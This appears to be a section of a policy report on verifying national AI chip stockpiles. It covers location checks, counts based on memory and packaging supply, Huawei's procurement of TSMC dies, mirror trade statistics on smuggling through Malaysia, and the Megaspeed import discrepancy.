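China probably has a lot of idle hardware as well. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the work done by China's AI systems takes at least 558,000 H100e. It assumes that only 20 percent of the country's chips are in use at a given moment, with the rest in transit, in reserve, waiting for installation or between training runs. This gives a total of 2.8 million H100e, of which about 2.2 million are not in use, or 22 times the example reserve. The 20 percent is little more than an informed guess, and lowering it to 19 percent adds almost 150,000 H100e to the total. A separate count based on chip supply reached 2.7 million, which gives the total some support, though the two could agree by chance.

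Even small clusters spend time in boxes before they are installed. NVIDIA tells buyers to prepare a secure room, separate from the data hall, that can hold up to 127 pallets. Smugglers similarly store chips in warehouses.

An international agreement would lead to still more shipments of idle chips, at least at first. Scher and colleagues want governments to move clusters below 1,000 H100e into monitored facilities, which would take months. During that time, trucks and depots full of AI chips would be common. Scher and colleagues propose that international inspectors accompany all major transfers, which would make it harder to divert a few truckloads.

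The parties can remove some of the ambiguity by requiring everyone to declare stored chips as well as running ones. Any undeclared chips that inspectors found in storage would then be a violation, whatever the owner intended to do with them. The owner could still claim a clerical error, though that would be harder to believe for 12,500 servers than for 50.

### Location checks and chips that can't answer

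Several proposals would have AI chips report where they are. Scher and Thiergart describe a method in which a chip exchanges messages with servers in known places. No signal travels faster than light, so the time each reply takes limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometers away. The chip signs its replies with a secret key. If the owner extracts the key, another device can answer in the chip's place.

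A chip without power can't respond to a verifier. The missing response is informative only if the verifier already knows that the chip exists and expects a response, so it can't reveal a chip that no one registered.

Flagging every registered chip that stops reporting would produce many false positives. If faults, shipping or storage kept 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips from reporting on a given day, 200,000 chips would be flagged, twice the example reserve. A workable rule would probably give owners a few weeks to switch a flagged chip on or show it to an inspector. Owners would then have to account for each stored chip by producing it or explaining its loss.

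Scher and colleagues note that existing chips have no tracking firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware), so their owners would have to install it. They suggest encouraging this by bundling the firmware with security updates, but an owner can refuse an update, and a server stored without power never receives one. Some of the technology needed for tracking already exists. Lenovo's GB300 rack has a security chip that lets a server prove its identity to a remote computer, but this doesn't reveal the server's location.

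A different design, the hardware lock that Scher and colleagues mention, would work on stored chips. It stops a chip from working unless several parties regularly renew its license. A chip stored for two years would come out with an expired license and be unusable until the other parties renewed it. Manufacturers would have to build the lock into new chips, so it would not affect the H100s in the running example. The lock would also have to withstand tampering by a state with plenty of time to take the chips apart.

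In the United States, the main proposal is the Chip Security Act, which aims to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report from a research center at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for enforcing export controls. A House committee passed a version of the Act in March 2026, and in November Congress was considering including it in the annual defense bill. The Act had not become law as of early December.

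Reports conflict on whether the industry thinks the checks would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's staff told him they could do it. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

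The proposed Chip Security Act would allow several kinds of check, including inspections, company statements and signals from the chips. Only an inspection can directly confirm where an unpowered chip is. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections instead of surprise ones, so owners could move chips before the inspectors arrive. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the bill becomes law to impose the requirement. The requirement would apply only to chips that leave the United States or change hands abroad, so it would not cover a reserve that an American company or agency built up at home.

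### Before storage and after it

Because a stored reserve is hard to find, the verifier's best chances to detect it come when the owner acquires the chips and when the owner installs them. Installation makes the reserve detectable again through its power use and cooling. At NVIDIA's figure of 40,000 Rubin chips per 100 MW, the 344 newer racks would need about 62 MW, less than half what the H100s would need but still far too much for an ordinary building. At HPE's ratio of one cooling unit for every eight GB300 racks, they would also need 43 cooling units, each the size of a large cabinet, along with pipes, coolant and people who can connect them.

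The time available for detection depends on how well the owner has prepared. If the owner has to build a data center first, the construction will be visible in satellite images for a year or more. If a declared data center has an empty hall with power and cooling already in place, nothing changes outside until the fans start. At an assumed 100 servers a day, installing 12,500 would take about four months. If 100 small sites were ready in advance and crews installed five servers a day at each, installation would take 25 days, and no site would draw more than 1.3 MW of IT power.

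An owner who takes that route may be able to store and install the chips without producing a signal that a satellite or power meter could reliably detect. The verifier would then depend on informants, or on records from when the owner was buying the chips and their parts.

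## Purchases of memory, networking and other components

Meters and cameras can miss a stored reserve of chips, but factories had to make those chips, and the owner will need equipment to connect them. Some of the parts have only a few possible suppliers, whose records could show how many chips exist.

### From wafer to cluster

Making AI chips starts with a silicon wafer 30 centimeters across, on which a factory prints dozens of processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The factory tests the dies and cuts them apart, and an advanced packaging line mounts them beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) on a thin layer of wiring. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced dies, also dominates packaging and calls its version CoWoS. Other companies build the packaged chips into servers, and the buyer adds switches, cables, power equipment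 and cooling.

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* covers the parts inside the chip. It estimates how much of the world's supply went to NVIDIA, Google, AMD and Amazon, the four largest American designers of AI chips.

| Part | Main suppliers | Share the four designers used in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced processor wafers | TSMC, with about 90 percent | About 10 percent |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | About 87 percent |
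| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | About 90 percent |
| Switches and transceivers | Many, including NVIDIA and Cisco | No estimate |
| Power and cooling equipment | Many | No estimate |

Packaging and HBM are the best places to count, because they have few suppliers and go almost entirely into AI chips. Processor wafers also have few suppliers, but most of them become chips for phones and computers. According to Epoch AI, Apple alone probably uses more of TSMC's 3-nanometer wafers than all four AI chip designers together. (Chipmakers name each generation of their process in nanometers, with smaller numbers for newer ones.)

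### Counting chips from their parts

The scarcest part limits how many chips a factory can make:

$$\text{chips possible} = \min\left(\frac{\text{good dies}}{\text{dies per chip}},\ \frac{\text{HBM stacks}}{\text{stacks per chip}},\ \text{packaging capacity}\right) \times \text{packaging yield}.$$

Packaging yield is the share of packages that work. When a package fails, the factory can't recover the dies and memory in it, according to Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half*.

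Suppose the world's entire 2025 supply of parts had gone into NVIDIA's B200, which has two dies of about 800 square millimeters each and eight HBM stacks.

Epoch AI's estimates add up to 2.4 million wafers in the 5-nanometer family, which includes the process used for the B200. A wafer has room for about 62 B200 dies, and Epoch AI assumes that around 60 percent of them work. At two dies per chip, that is enough for about 45 million B200s.

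The market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was worth about $35 billion. At $15 per gigabyte, this bought 97 million stacks of 24 gigabytes, enough for 12.2 million chips.

NVIDIA used about 377,000 CoWoS packaging wafers, or 59 percent of the supply, so the total supply was around 640,000 wafers. About 16 packages of the B200's size fit on a wafer, so the total supply was enough for about 10.2 million packages.

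With an assumed packaging yield of 90 percent,

$$\min(45,\ 12.2,\ 10.2) \times 0.9 \approx 9.2\ \text{million chips}.$$

This ceiling assumes that factories made only one product. They actually made a mix of chips, and Epoch AI estimates that NVIDIA sold 4.5 million. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time. The B300 is similar to the B200 but has 288 gigabytes of memory instead of 192.

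| Assumption changed | Scarcest part | Chips possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Packaging | 9.2 million B200s |
| Die yield of 40 percent | Packaging | 9.2 million B200s |
| Packaging yield of 95 percent | Packaging | 9.7 million B200s |
| 15 packages per wafer | Packaging | 8.6 million B200s |
| All chips are B300s | Memory | 7.3 million B300s |
| All chips are B300s, memory costs $17 per gigabyte | Memory | 6.4 million B300s |

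A large error in die yield doesn't change the count here, because dies are plentiful, but an error of one percentage point in packaging yield changes it by about 100,000 chips. A B200 counts as roughly 2.3 H100e, so this is a difference of about 230,000 H100e, more than twice the reserve in the running example. The product mix matters even more, since switching to the B300 makes memory the scarcest part and lowers the count by almost two million chips.

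Die yield matters when a verifier tracks a particular purchase order. A factory gets enough good dies from 10,000 wafers for 124,000 B200s at a yield of 40 percent and 217,000 at 70 percent, Epoch AI's low and high estimates of yield. The difference is about 210,000 H100e, from less than 2 percent of the wafers TSMC made in this family in the last quarter of 2025.

Public data are much too coarse to reveal the example reserve. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and analysts' figures for the end of 2025 range from 65,000 to 75,000 wafers a month. The difference of 10,000 wafers alone could yield more than 300,000 H100e a month.

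Inspectors with access to the factories' own records could do far better, because they would know the yields instead of estimating them. They would still have to check the scrap, because a packaging line that recorded 1 percent of its good chips as failures could divert about 90,000 B200s a year from the total in this example. They would also have to check unsold stock. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report that NVIDIA held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which together have seven times the arithmetic speed of the example reserve.

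### Switches, cables and transceivers

A count of the parts inside chips doesn't show whether the chips have been connected to each other. In a training cluster, chips in different servers exchange results over a dedicated network. NVIDIA's *Major Components* lists 48 switches, 2,044 cables and 2,048 transceivers (modules that convert electrical signals into light and back) for this network in a cluster of 127 DGX B200 servers, with 1,016 chips. That is about two cables and two transceivers per chip, and one switch for every 21 chips.

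These ratios follow from the layout. Each chip has a cable to a switch in the lower of two layers. To prevent congestion, the lower switches have as many cables going up as coming down, so each chip accounts for a second cable. The two cables have four ends, and each transceiver serves two of them. Three of those ends plug into switches, which have 64 ports each. For a network with *L* layers,

$$\text{cables per chip} = L, \qquad \text{switches per chip} = \frac{2L - 1}{64}.$$

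Larger clusters need a third layer of switches. The formula gives 1,280 switches and 49,152 cables for 16,384 chips, which matches the figures in NVIDIA's *DGX SuperPOD Architecture*.

At the three-layer ratio, the single data center in the running example needs about 7,800 switches, 300,000 cables and 300,000 transceivers. (A three-layer network of these switches can connect at most 65,536 chips, so the owner would have to link two networks or buy bigger switches.) The 100 sites need only two layers each, and together they use about 4,700 switches and 200,000 cables, plus whatever links the sites to each other. The warehouse needs none of this equipment until the owner installs the chips, so a large order for switches could mean that the owner is about to start using a stored reserve.

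A verifier can compare a state's purchases with its declared clusters. A state with one million declared chips in large clusters needs about three million transceivers. If it buys 3.3 million, the other 300,000 could connect the whole hidden reserve, serve as a 10 percent stock of spares, or go to ordinary data centers, which use many of the same parts. The declared clusters also need networking equipment beyond what connects their chips. NVIDIA's list includes 16 more switches of the same model to connect storage.

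A buyer with many chips and few switches may be storing or reselling the chips. But the buyer may also be running each server separately to answer users' requests, or reusing an older network.

The ratios also vary between designs. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a newer system with at least one switch for every 10 chips, and a Cisco design has one for every 14. An unexplained order for 5,000 switches might therefore serve from 50,000 to 105,000 chips. In NVIDIA's B300 design, each chip connects to two separate networks, which lets twice as many servers share a two-layer layout. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, links 384 chips across 16 racks with optical connections, so a verifier who applied NVIDIA's ratios to a Huawei cluster would probably miscount the chips.

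Huawei also supplies its own networking equipment, so its purchases of finished switches reveal little. The chips inside those switches might still be traceable. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), writing for the chip industry research firm SemiAnalysis in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have its switch chips made at TSMC.

Apart from large gas turbines, which have few makers, power and cooling equipment is weaker evidence than networking, because every data center buys it.

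### Huawei's processor dies

Huawei used intermediaries to obtain processor dies for its Ascend AI chips. US export controls barred TSMC from making these dies for Huawei. According to heise online's *Mystery surrounding TSMC chips in Huawei accelerators*, Reuters and The Information reported that the Chinese company Sophgo ordered the dies and passed them on. Sophgo denies this.

The discovery came from examining a Huawei processor rather than from purchase records. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart to study them, found a die made by TSMC inside the processor. TSMC then stopped supplying the intermediaries and began an internal investigation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*.

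Estimating the size of the stockpile took longer. A public total appeared about five months after the first reports, and a higher one after almost a year. In autumn 2024, SemiAnalysis wrote that Huawei had obtained thousands of wafers this way, which it considered a fairly small amount compared with Chinese production. TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Acquired Over 2 Million AI Chip Dies Manufactured by TSMC* (2025) reports that in March 2025 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the number at more than two million dies. CSIS relied on what government officials had told it. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues had raised the figure to more than 2.9 million and concluded that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without these dies.

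In October 2025, TechInsights confirmed that several samples of Huawei's newer chip, the Ascend 910C, contained TSMC dies (Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025)). Each 910C uses two dies, so two million dies would be enough for a million chips, ignoring losses in packaging. IFP, another Washington think tank, cites reports that a 910C has about 60 percent of an H100's performance when answering users' requests. On that measure, the two million dies could supply about six of the example reserves.

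TSMC presumably knew how many wafers it had shipped, but it had misidentified the customer. A component count would have had the same weakness, because it shows how many parts exist but not who ends up with them. Epoch AI's data would have missed these dies because Epoch AI counts only 3- and 5-nanometer wafers, and the dies came from TSMC's 7-nanometer process.

Taking chips apart works only if someone can get a sample. Huawei sells its chips, but a state that kept a reserve for itself would not need to release any. After the discovery, the United States introduced a rule requiring chip factories to check their customers more carefully. Patel and colleagues consider such checks insufficient.

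### Memory bought before the controls

China acquired most of its HBM stockpile legally. On December 2, 2024, the United States announced controls on advanced HBM and required full compliance by December 31. The plans had leaked almost six months earlier, according to IFP, and Chinese buyers used the time to stock up. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 11.4 million stacks, including 7 million between the announcement and the deadline. Other suppliers and routes brought the total to 13 million. At eight stacks per chip, that is enough for 1.6 million Ascend 910Cs.

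Negotiations over a cap on AI chips would probably cause a similar rush to buy. A state that expected a limit could buy memory, dies or whole chips before it had to declare anything, so a verifier would need sales records from well before the agreement began.

The purchases were broadly known, but outsiders needed months to estimate their size. CSIS reported in March 2025 that Huawei had enough HBM for more than a year of production, and the estimate of 13 million stacks was public by September. The stockpile is also visible in the component data published in May 2026 with Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI works out from chip sales how much HBM the four American designers used, and subtracts this from the world's supply. The remainder was $2.65 billion, or 36 percent of the supply, in the last quarter of 2024. It fell to 15 percent in the next quarter,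 after the controls took effect.

Samsung's 7 million stacks would explain $1.3 to $1.7 billion of the remainder if they held 16 gigabytes each and cost $12 to $15 per gigabyte. The match supports the method, but it is not a blind test, because Epoch AI already knew about the stockpile when it interpreted the remainder. Epoch AI also warns that the remainder includes unused capacity, other companies' purchases and errors in its model, and that its quarterly figures are less reliable than its annual ones.

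A reserve as large as the one in the running example would be much harder to see. Its 100,000 H100s contain 8 million gigabytes of HBM, or 500,000 stacks of 16 gigabytes each, which is less than 4 percent of China's stockpile. At $15 per gigabyte, this memory is worth $120 million. The unexplained remainder for 2025 was roughly $3.5 billion, almost 30 times as much.

Some HBM allegedly continued to reach China after the controls through two distributors of Samsung's products, CoAsia and Faraday. Patel and colleagues say that the companies supplied nonfunctional chips with HBM attached, presumably because the buyers wanted the memory. Both distributors publish their revenue every month, and analysts noticed sharp increases. SemiAnalysis disclosed the scheme privately in late January 2025 and publicly later. The distributors' revenues have returned to normal, so Patel and colleagues believe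 the scheme has stopped. Epoch AI estimated from the excess revenue how much memory got through, but calls the result highly speculative. A distributor that published only annual accounts, or sold many other products, would have been harder to catch.

### China's own memory

The more parts China makes itself, the less can be learned about its chips from foreign suppliers' records. In a 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with a combined capacity of 880,000 H100 equivalents, and breaks the total down by where the memory comes from.

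| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory that Chinese firms can supply | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the 2024 stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Foreign HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Even perfect records from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron would account for only the 510,000 chips with foreign HBM, about a third of the total. Half of the chips use no HBM. Their memory probably resembles that in phones and laptops, which is too common to indicate AI chips. Huawei designed this version for the stage of answering a request where fast memory matters least, so slower memory reduces its performance less than it would in other work.

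Most sources agree that HBM is the main bottleneck for Chinese AI chips in 2026, but they disagree on how quickly China can make its own. According to Tom's Hardware, China's largest memory maker, CXMT, planned to start mass-producing HBM3, the generation used in the H100, during 2026 and had reportedly sent samples to Huawei. In January, TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reported that CXMT's HBM was still in early verification and that technical problems were delaying mass production. Later in the year, Wccftech's *China's Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* relayed a Korean report that mass production in 2026 was unlikely. If the Korean report is right, Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 chips with Chinese HBM is probably too high, as is the similar forecast of 250,000 to 300,000 that Patel and colleagues had made a year earlier.

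The HBM shortage makes China's output easier to estimate for now, because it limits how many of the best chips China can make. That should change as the stockpile runs out and domestic production grows. Epoch AI expects Huawei to be able to make about one million H100e a year by 2028 with Chinese HBM alone. This would be only about 1 percent of NVIDIA's output, but enough to fill ten of the example reserves every year.

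Koopmanschap and Barten argue that inspectors could track every new chip because only three companies make HBM and TSMC makes almost all advanced dies. Chinese production weakens this argument, because inspectors would also need access to two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and the smaller XMC, and to SMIC, which makes most of China's advanced processors. China might well grant this access under a treaty, but a verifier without access would have to estimate production from the machines Chinese factories buy.

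Purchases of chip-stacking equipment are a noisy signal of AI chip production. Besi, a Dutch company, makes machines that bond dies directly on top of one another, and China's share of its sales rose from about 27 percent in the first half of 2025 to 45 percent in the fourth quarter. But Huawei plans to use this kind of stacking in phone chips for several years before using it in its Ascend AI chips in 2030, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean more AI chips soon.

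## Customs records and mirror trade statistics

Memory, processor dies and finished servers often cross borders on their way to a buyer, and someone files a customs entry at each crossing. A chip packaged in Taiwan may be installed in a server in Mexico and then shipped to a customer elsewhere, so it can appear in the records of three or four countries. Most governments add up the entries and publish monthly totals.

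### What a customs entry holds

A customs entry gives the goods' value, weight, quantity and country of origin, and names the exporter and the consignee (the firm due to receive them). It also has a short description of the goods and a trade code. Nearly every country bases its codes on the Harmonized System, in which the first six digits mean the same thing in every country that uses it.

Customs entries usually don't give the chip model. The Harmonized System has no separate code for AI chips, and the shipper may describe the goods only as "server". Entries rarely include serial numbers, so inspectors usually can't match an entry to a particular machine. US exporters also report an export-control number that separates restricted chips from ordinary ones, but US law keeps those filings confidential.

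| Code | AI hardware it covers | Ordinary goods with the same code |
|---|---|---|
| 8471.50 (processing units) | AI servers | Web servers, office computers sold without a screen |
| 8471.80 (other computer units) | Some accelerator cards | Graphics cards for games |
| 8473.30 (computer parts) | Boards carrying AI chips | Motherboards, memory modules, laptop parts |
| 8542.31 (processors and controllers) | Packaged chips not yet on a board | Processors for phones, cars and PCs |

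These categories are very large because they also include ordinary goods. The Federal Reserve's (2026) monthly series of AI-related imports worldwide was already at about $24 billion in January 2022, before NVIDIA released the H100. *Is Taiwan's AI engine on fire?* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that data-processing machines made up 33.5 percent of Taiwan's $574.3 billion of exports in the first eight months of 2026. That is about $192 billion, and the reserve in the running example would be 1.6 percent of it.

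### Comparing both sides of a border

Mirror trade statistics compare what one country records as exports with what its partner records as imports:

$$\text{gap} = \text{reported imports} - \text{reported exports} \times (1 + \text{freight and insurance}).$$

The last term accounts for transport costs, which importing countries usually include in the value and exporting countries don't. The International Monetary Fund's rule of thumb for goods in general is 6 percent. For AI servers, which are very valuable for their weight, 1 percent is probably closer.

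Epoch AI's researcher Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, applied the method to servers. China recorded $3.8 billion of imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. With 6 percent for freight and insurance,

$$3.8 - 0.6 \times 1.06 \approx \$3.2\ \text{billion}.$$

Using 1 percent instead changes the result by only $30 million. At the price used earlier, about $31,000 per H100, $3.2 billion would buy roughly 100,000 chips, which happens to be the size of the example reserve. The real number could be much lower, since some of the servers may be ordinary. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) also notes that smuggled hardware can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If the Chinese entries used those resale prices, the same sum would buy only 50,000 to 70,000 H100s.

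The direction of the gap fits smuggling. Malaysia began requiring permits for shipments of American AI chips in 2025 (Associated Press, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, Fortune, 2026), so an exporter without one has a reason to lie. A buyer in China has less reason to lie, because selling the restricted chips is legal there. But the gap could also have several innocent causes, some of which can account for more than $3.2 billion.

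### Innocent reasons for a gap

Re-exports could explain part of the $3.2 billion gap. Under international guidelines, countries should record imports by country of origin and exports by last known destination. If one of Malaysia's server factories sells a server to a trader in Hong Kong, who sends it on to Shanghai, China records an import from Malaysia and Malaysia records an export to Hong Kong. An analyst could check for this by looking for a matching surplus in Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong and Singapore.

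The origin rule also complicates the smuggling explanation. If contractors in Taiwan built the smuggled servers, an accurate Chinese import record would list Taiwan as the origin, and the servers would not appear in the Malaysia–China comparison. So either the importers declared the wrong origin, or someone did enough work on the servers in Malaysia to change it, or something else accounts for part of the gap.

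NVIDIA's annual report for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025 attributes 18 percent of revenue, or about $23.7 billion, to customers billed in Singapore, but less than 2 percent, or under $2.6 billion, to shipments there. Large customers centralize their invoices in Singapore and have the hardware shipped elsewhere. Comparing billed revenue with Singapore's imports would therefore show an apparent gap of more than $21 billion in hardware, enough for almost seven of the example reserves, even if no chips had been smuggled.

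When a sale is billed in one country and the goods are shipped to another, this mainly misleads people who compare company accounts with trade data, because customs statistics are supposed to follow the goods instead of the invoice. But it also creates a mirror gap if the exporter enters the billing address as the destination. NVIDIA's accounts are little help in checking imports by countries such as Malaysia, because the company reported revenue by billing location and did not have to disclose where the hardware went. TrendForce relays a report that Malaysia imported $5.33 billion of AI processors between February and April 2025, about an eighth of the revenue that NVIDIA expected for the quarter.

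One country may file a board with AI chips under the code for computer parts, while its trading partner files it under the code for processing units. Even published figures from a single agency can be hard to reconcile. For March 2025, TrendForce puts Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia at $2.4 billion, up from $161 million a year earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* gives $1.87 billion, up from $402 million. Both cite Taiwan's International Trade Administration, so they probably counted different codes. The difference of over $500 million would pay for a sixth of the example reserve. Adding up all the relevant codes reduces this problem but includes more ordinary goods.

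The freight estimate also matters more on a route this busy. At $2.4 billion a month, a freight estimate of 1 percent rather than 6 percent changes the result by $120 million a month, or about $1.4 billion a year.

Servers that leave Taiwan on the last day of March can appear in Malaysia's April figures. At the same monthly rate, a week's delay moves more than $500 million from one month to the next. Comparing totals over two years, as Juniewicz does, removes most of this timing error.

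Many airports and ports have free zones, where goods can wait without formally entering the country, and some governments leave these goods out of their statistics. Taiwan might therefore record an export of servers to Malaysia with no matching Malaysian import, because the servers were transferred between planes in a free zone.

### How well the method finds smuggling

Economists have used mirror gaps to study smuggling since the 1960s. In *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, Raymond Fisman and Shang-Jin Wei (2004) compared Hong Kong's recorded exports to China with China's recorded imports, product by product. Evasion rose by about 3 percent for each additional percentage point of tax on a product. Differences in timing or freight would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

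Their later paper, *The Smuggling of Art, and the Art of Smuggling* (2009), is closer to the case of AI chips because it deals with goods that are often illegal to export but legal to import. Fisman and Wei compared US imports of antiques and cultural objects with the exports that other countries recorded. The gap between the two was larger for exporting countries with more corruption. They found no such pattern for toys, which there is no need to smuggle out of a country.

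Both papers find patterns across many products or countries, where unrelated errors tend to cancel out. A gap on a single route is much weaker evidence. In 2016, a report for the UN trade body UNCTAD treated a $78 billion discrepancy in South Africa's gold trade as under-invoicing, but critics showed that the comparison missed much of the gold because of how South Africa had recorded it.

Based on the toy test, an analyst could check the Malaysian figures by calculating the same gap for printers or other electronics that face no export controls. If only servers showed a large gap, and it grew as export controls tightened, smuggling would become considerably more likely. If every kind of electronics showed a similar gap, the origin rule would be a better explanation.

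### Records that name firms

Individual customs entries can identify a buyer, which monthly totals can't. Some countries release or sell these entries, and commercial data companies collect them. AEOW/INPACT's *China gets Nvidia GPU for the ai race through Vietnam and Malaysia* (2025), an open-source investigation, used such data to trace six shipments of A100s and H100s, worth $642,060 in total, to two Chinese companies. One trail ran through a firm called Etron in Vietnam to another called Etron in Suzhou.

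C4ADS (2026), a Washington nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments of restricted NVIDIA chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the mirror gap between Malaysia and China. C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents, and says the true volume is almost certainly higher. This kind of search would miss a smuggler who wrote "server" instead of "H100" on the form, or one who shipped through a country that keeps its customs entries private.

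The government of a transit country may not have a usable list of chip buyers. In December 2026, Malaysia asked the United States for the names of firms importing advanced NVIDIA chips, according to CNA's *Malaysia asks US for names of firms importing advanced Nvidia chips* (2026). The minister responsible, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the authorities lacked proper records on chip customers in the country.

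### Megaspeed's imports and inventory

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a rare case where a firm's import records can be compared with a count of its chips. It put NVIDIA servers in Southeast Asian data centers and rented them to Chinese companies, which is generally legal. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, cites Bloomberg's finding that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 NVIDIA chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. In late 2025, NVIDIA inventoried Megaspeed's sites at the US government's request and found about 86,000 chips.

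That leaves 50,000 chips, or 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI treats most of them as B200s and puts the total at about 111,000 H100e, slightly more than the example reserve. In this case, import records and a physical count were enough to raise the question of a hidden reserve of that size, without satellite images or power meter readings.

The difference doesn't prove that any chips went to China. It would do so only if the inventory covered every place where Megaspeed kept hardware, the import total counted each chip only once, and the company had no chips in transit and had sold none legally.

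Timing could explain a good part of the gap. Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025, for about $787 million, according to Malaysian records reported by Bloomberg and cited in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the total of 136,000 includes these chips and they arrived after the inventory, about 32,000 chips remain unexplained.

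NVIDIA's account of the inventory has changed. In mid-November 2025, it told Bloomberg that everything was where it should be. In December, it said it had since checked more warehouses and found the missing hardware there, but gave no number. Later it said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said NVIDIA "counted every one". However, NVIDIA had told US officials that it visited eight data center operators, and two of them said they held no hardware from Megaspeed. NVIDIA declined to comment on that.

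Stanciuc also reports that NVIDIA gave US officials a count of the chips its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed, and that Bloomberg found the count 50,000 too low. If these are the same 50,000 chips, NVIDIA may have checked the sites against an incomplete list and found everything on it. That would explain its first statement, though the public reports don't settle the matter. Any verifier faces a similar risk, because an inventory can match a seller's list even if both leave out the same chips. The import records therefore have to come from someone other than the seller.

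The November imports are also hard to reconcile with NVIDIA's statement that it stopped all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. NVIDIA says the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components. Megaspeed also bought through NVIDIA's partners, so another supplier may have delivered the servers.

Megaspeed denies smuggling chips. It says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). A census could settle the question if it recorded serial numbers and an independent party compared them with complete sales records. Malaysia's trade ministry says the company's local affiliate imports servers for use in data centers it rents there (Tan, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*,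 2026). The ministry is checking with customs whether any of the servers have left the country, and says it has never cleared the company (AsiaOne, *Malaysia probes possible chip re-exports by S'pore-based Megaspeed's subsidiary SpeedMatrix*, 2026).

Evidence from late November 2026 strengthens the suspicion but does not settle it. The US Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, citing a significant risk of diversion, but did not say that any had occurred (Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026)). Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's founder, Alice Huang (Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026)). Linking those chips to Megaspeed's imports would require serial numbers or a paper trail.

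Reuters then obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals at Megaspeed, including $13.3 billion of contracts for restricted NVIDIA hardware. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the story, notes that the documents do not show hardware reaching China. Epoch AI, writing before any of this came out, treated the missing chips as weaker evidence than an indictment and allowed that Megaspeed might have diverted none.

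### Value per kilogram

Customs officers can test a description by dividing the declared value by the weight. A DGX H100 costs about $250,000 and weighs 130 kilograms without its packaging, so

$$\frac{\$250{,}000}{130\ \text{kg}} \approx \$1{,}900\ \text{per kilogram}.$$

Malaysian customs officers have found AI servers declared as "electric components" and "computer components". A server labeled this way but declared at its true value would have an unusually high value per kilogram. If ordinary electrical components are assumed to be worth around $50 per kilogram, though the real figure varies a lot, the server's value per kilogram would be 38 times that.

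The test works much less well for computer components. A box of processors or memory modules can easily be worth more per kilogram than an AI server, so the test would flag a correctly declared shipment as readily as a falsely declared one. Phones are also hard to distinguish from AI servers this way.

A smuggler can also lie about the value. If he declared the server at $50 per kilogram, or about $6,500 in total, the entry would look normal. The officer would need another record to contradict the declared value, such as a bank transfer, an insurance policy or the exporter's invoice.

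Weight would do little to stop smugglers from shipping racks of AI chips as freight, although Huang has used it as an argument against smuggling. In 2025, he pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons, according to 3DTested's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says ‘There’s no evidence of any AI chip diversion’*. At the price in Megaspeed's import records, a rack of 72 GB300s is worth about $3.2 million, or roughly $1,800 per kilogram. Even at an assumed $10 per kilogram, flying it would add less than 1 percent to its cost.

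### Chips and states that leave no trade record

Customs records cover only goods that cross a border. The chips that Huawei sells inside China never pass through customs as finished products, although the foreign memory in some of them does. Huawei's expected output for 2026 would be enough for almost nine of the example reserves. Customs records also don't show servers being moved to a reserve within the United States. Once a server has entered the country, or a factory in Texas has built it, the owner can move it to any state without filing a customs entry.

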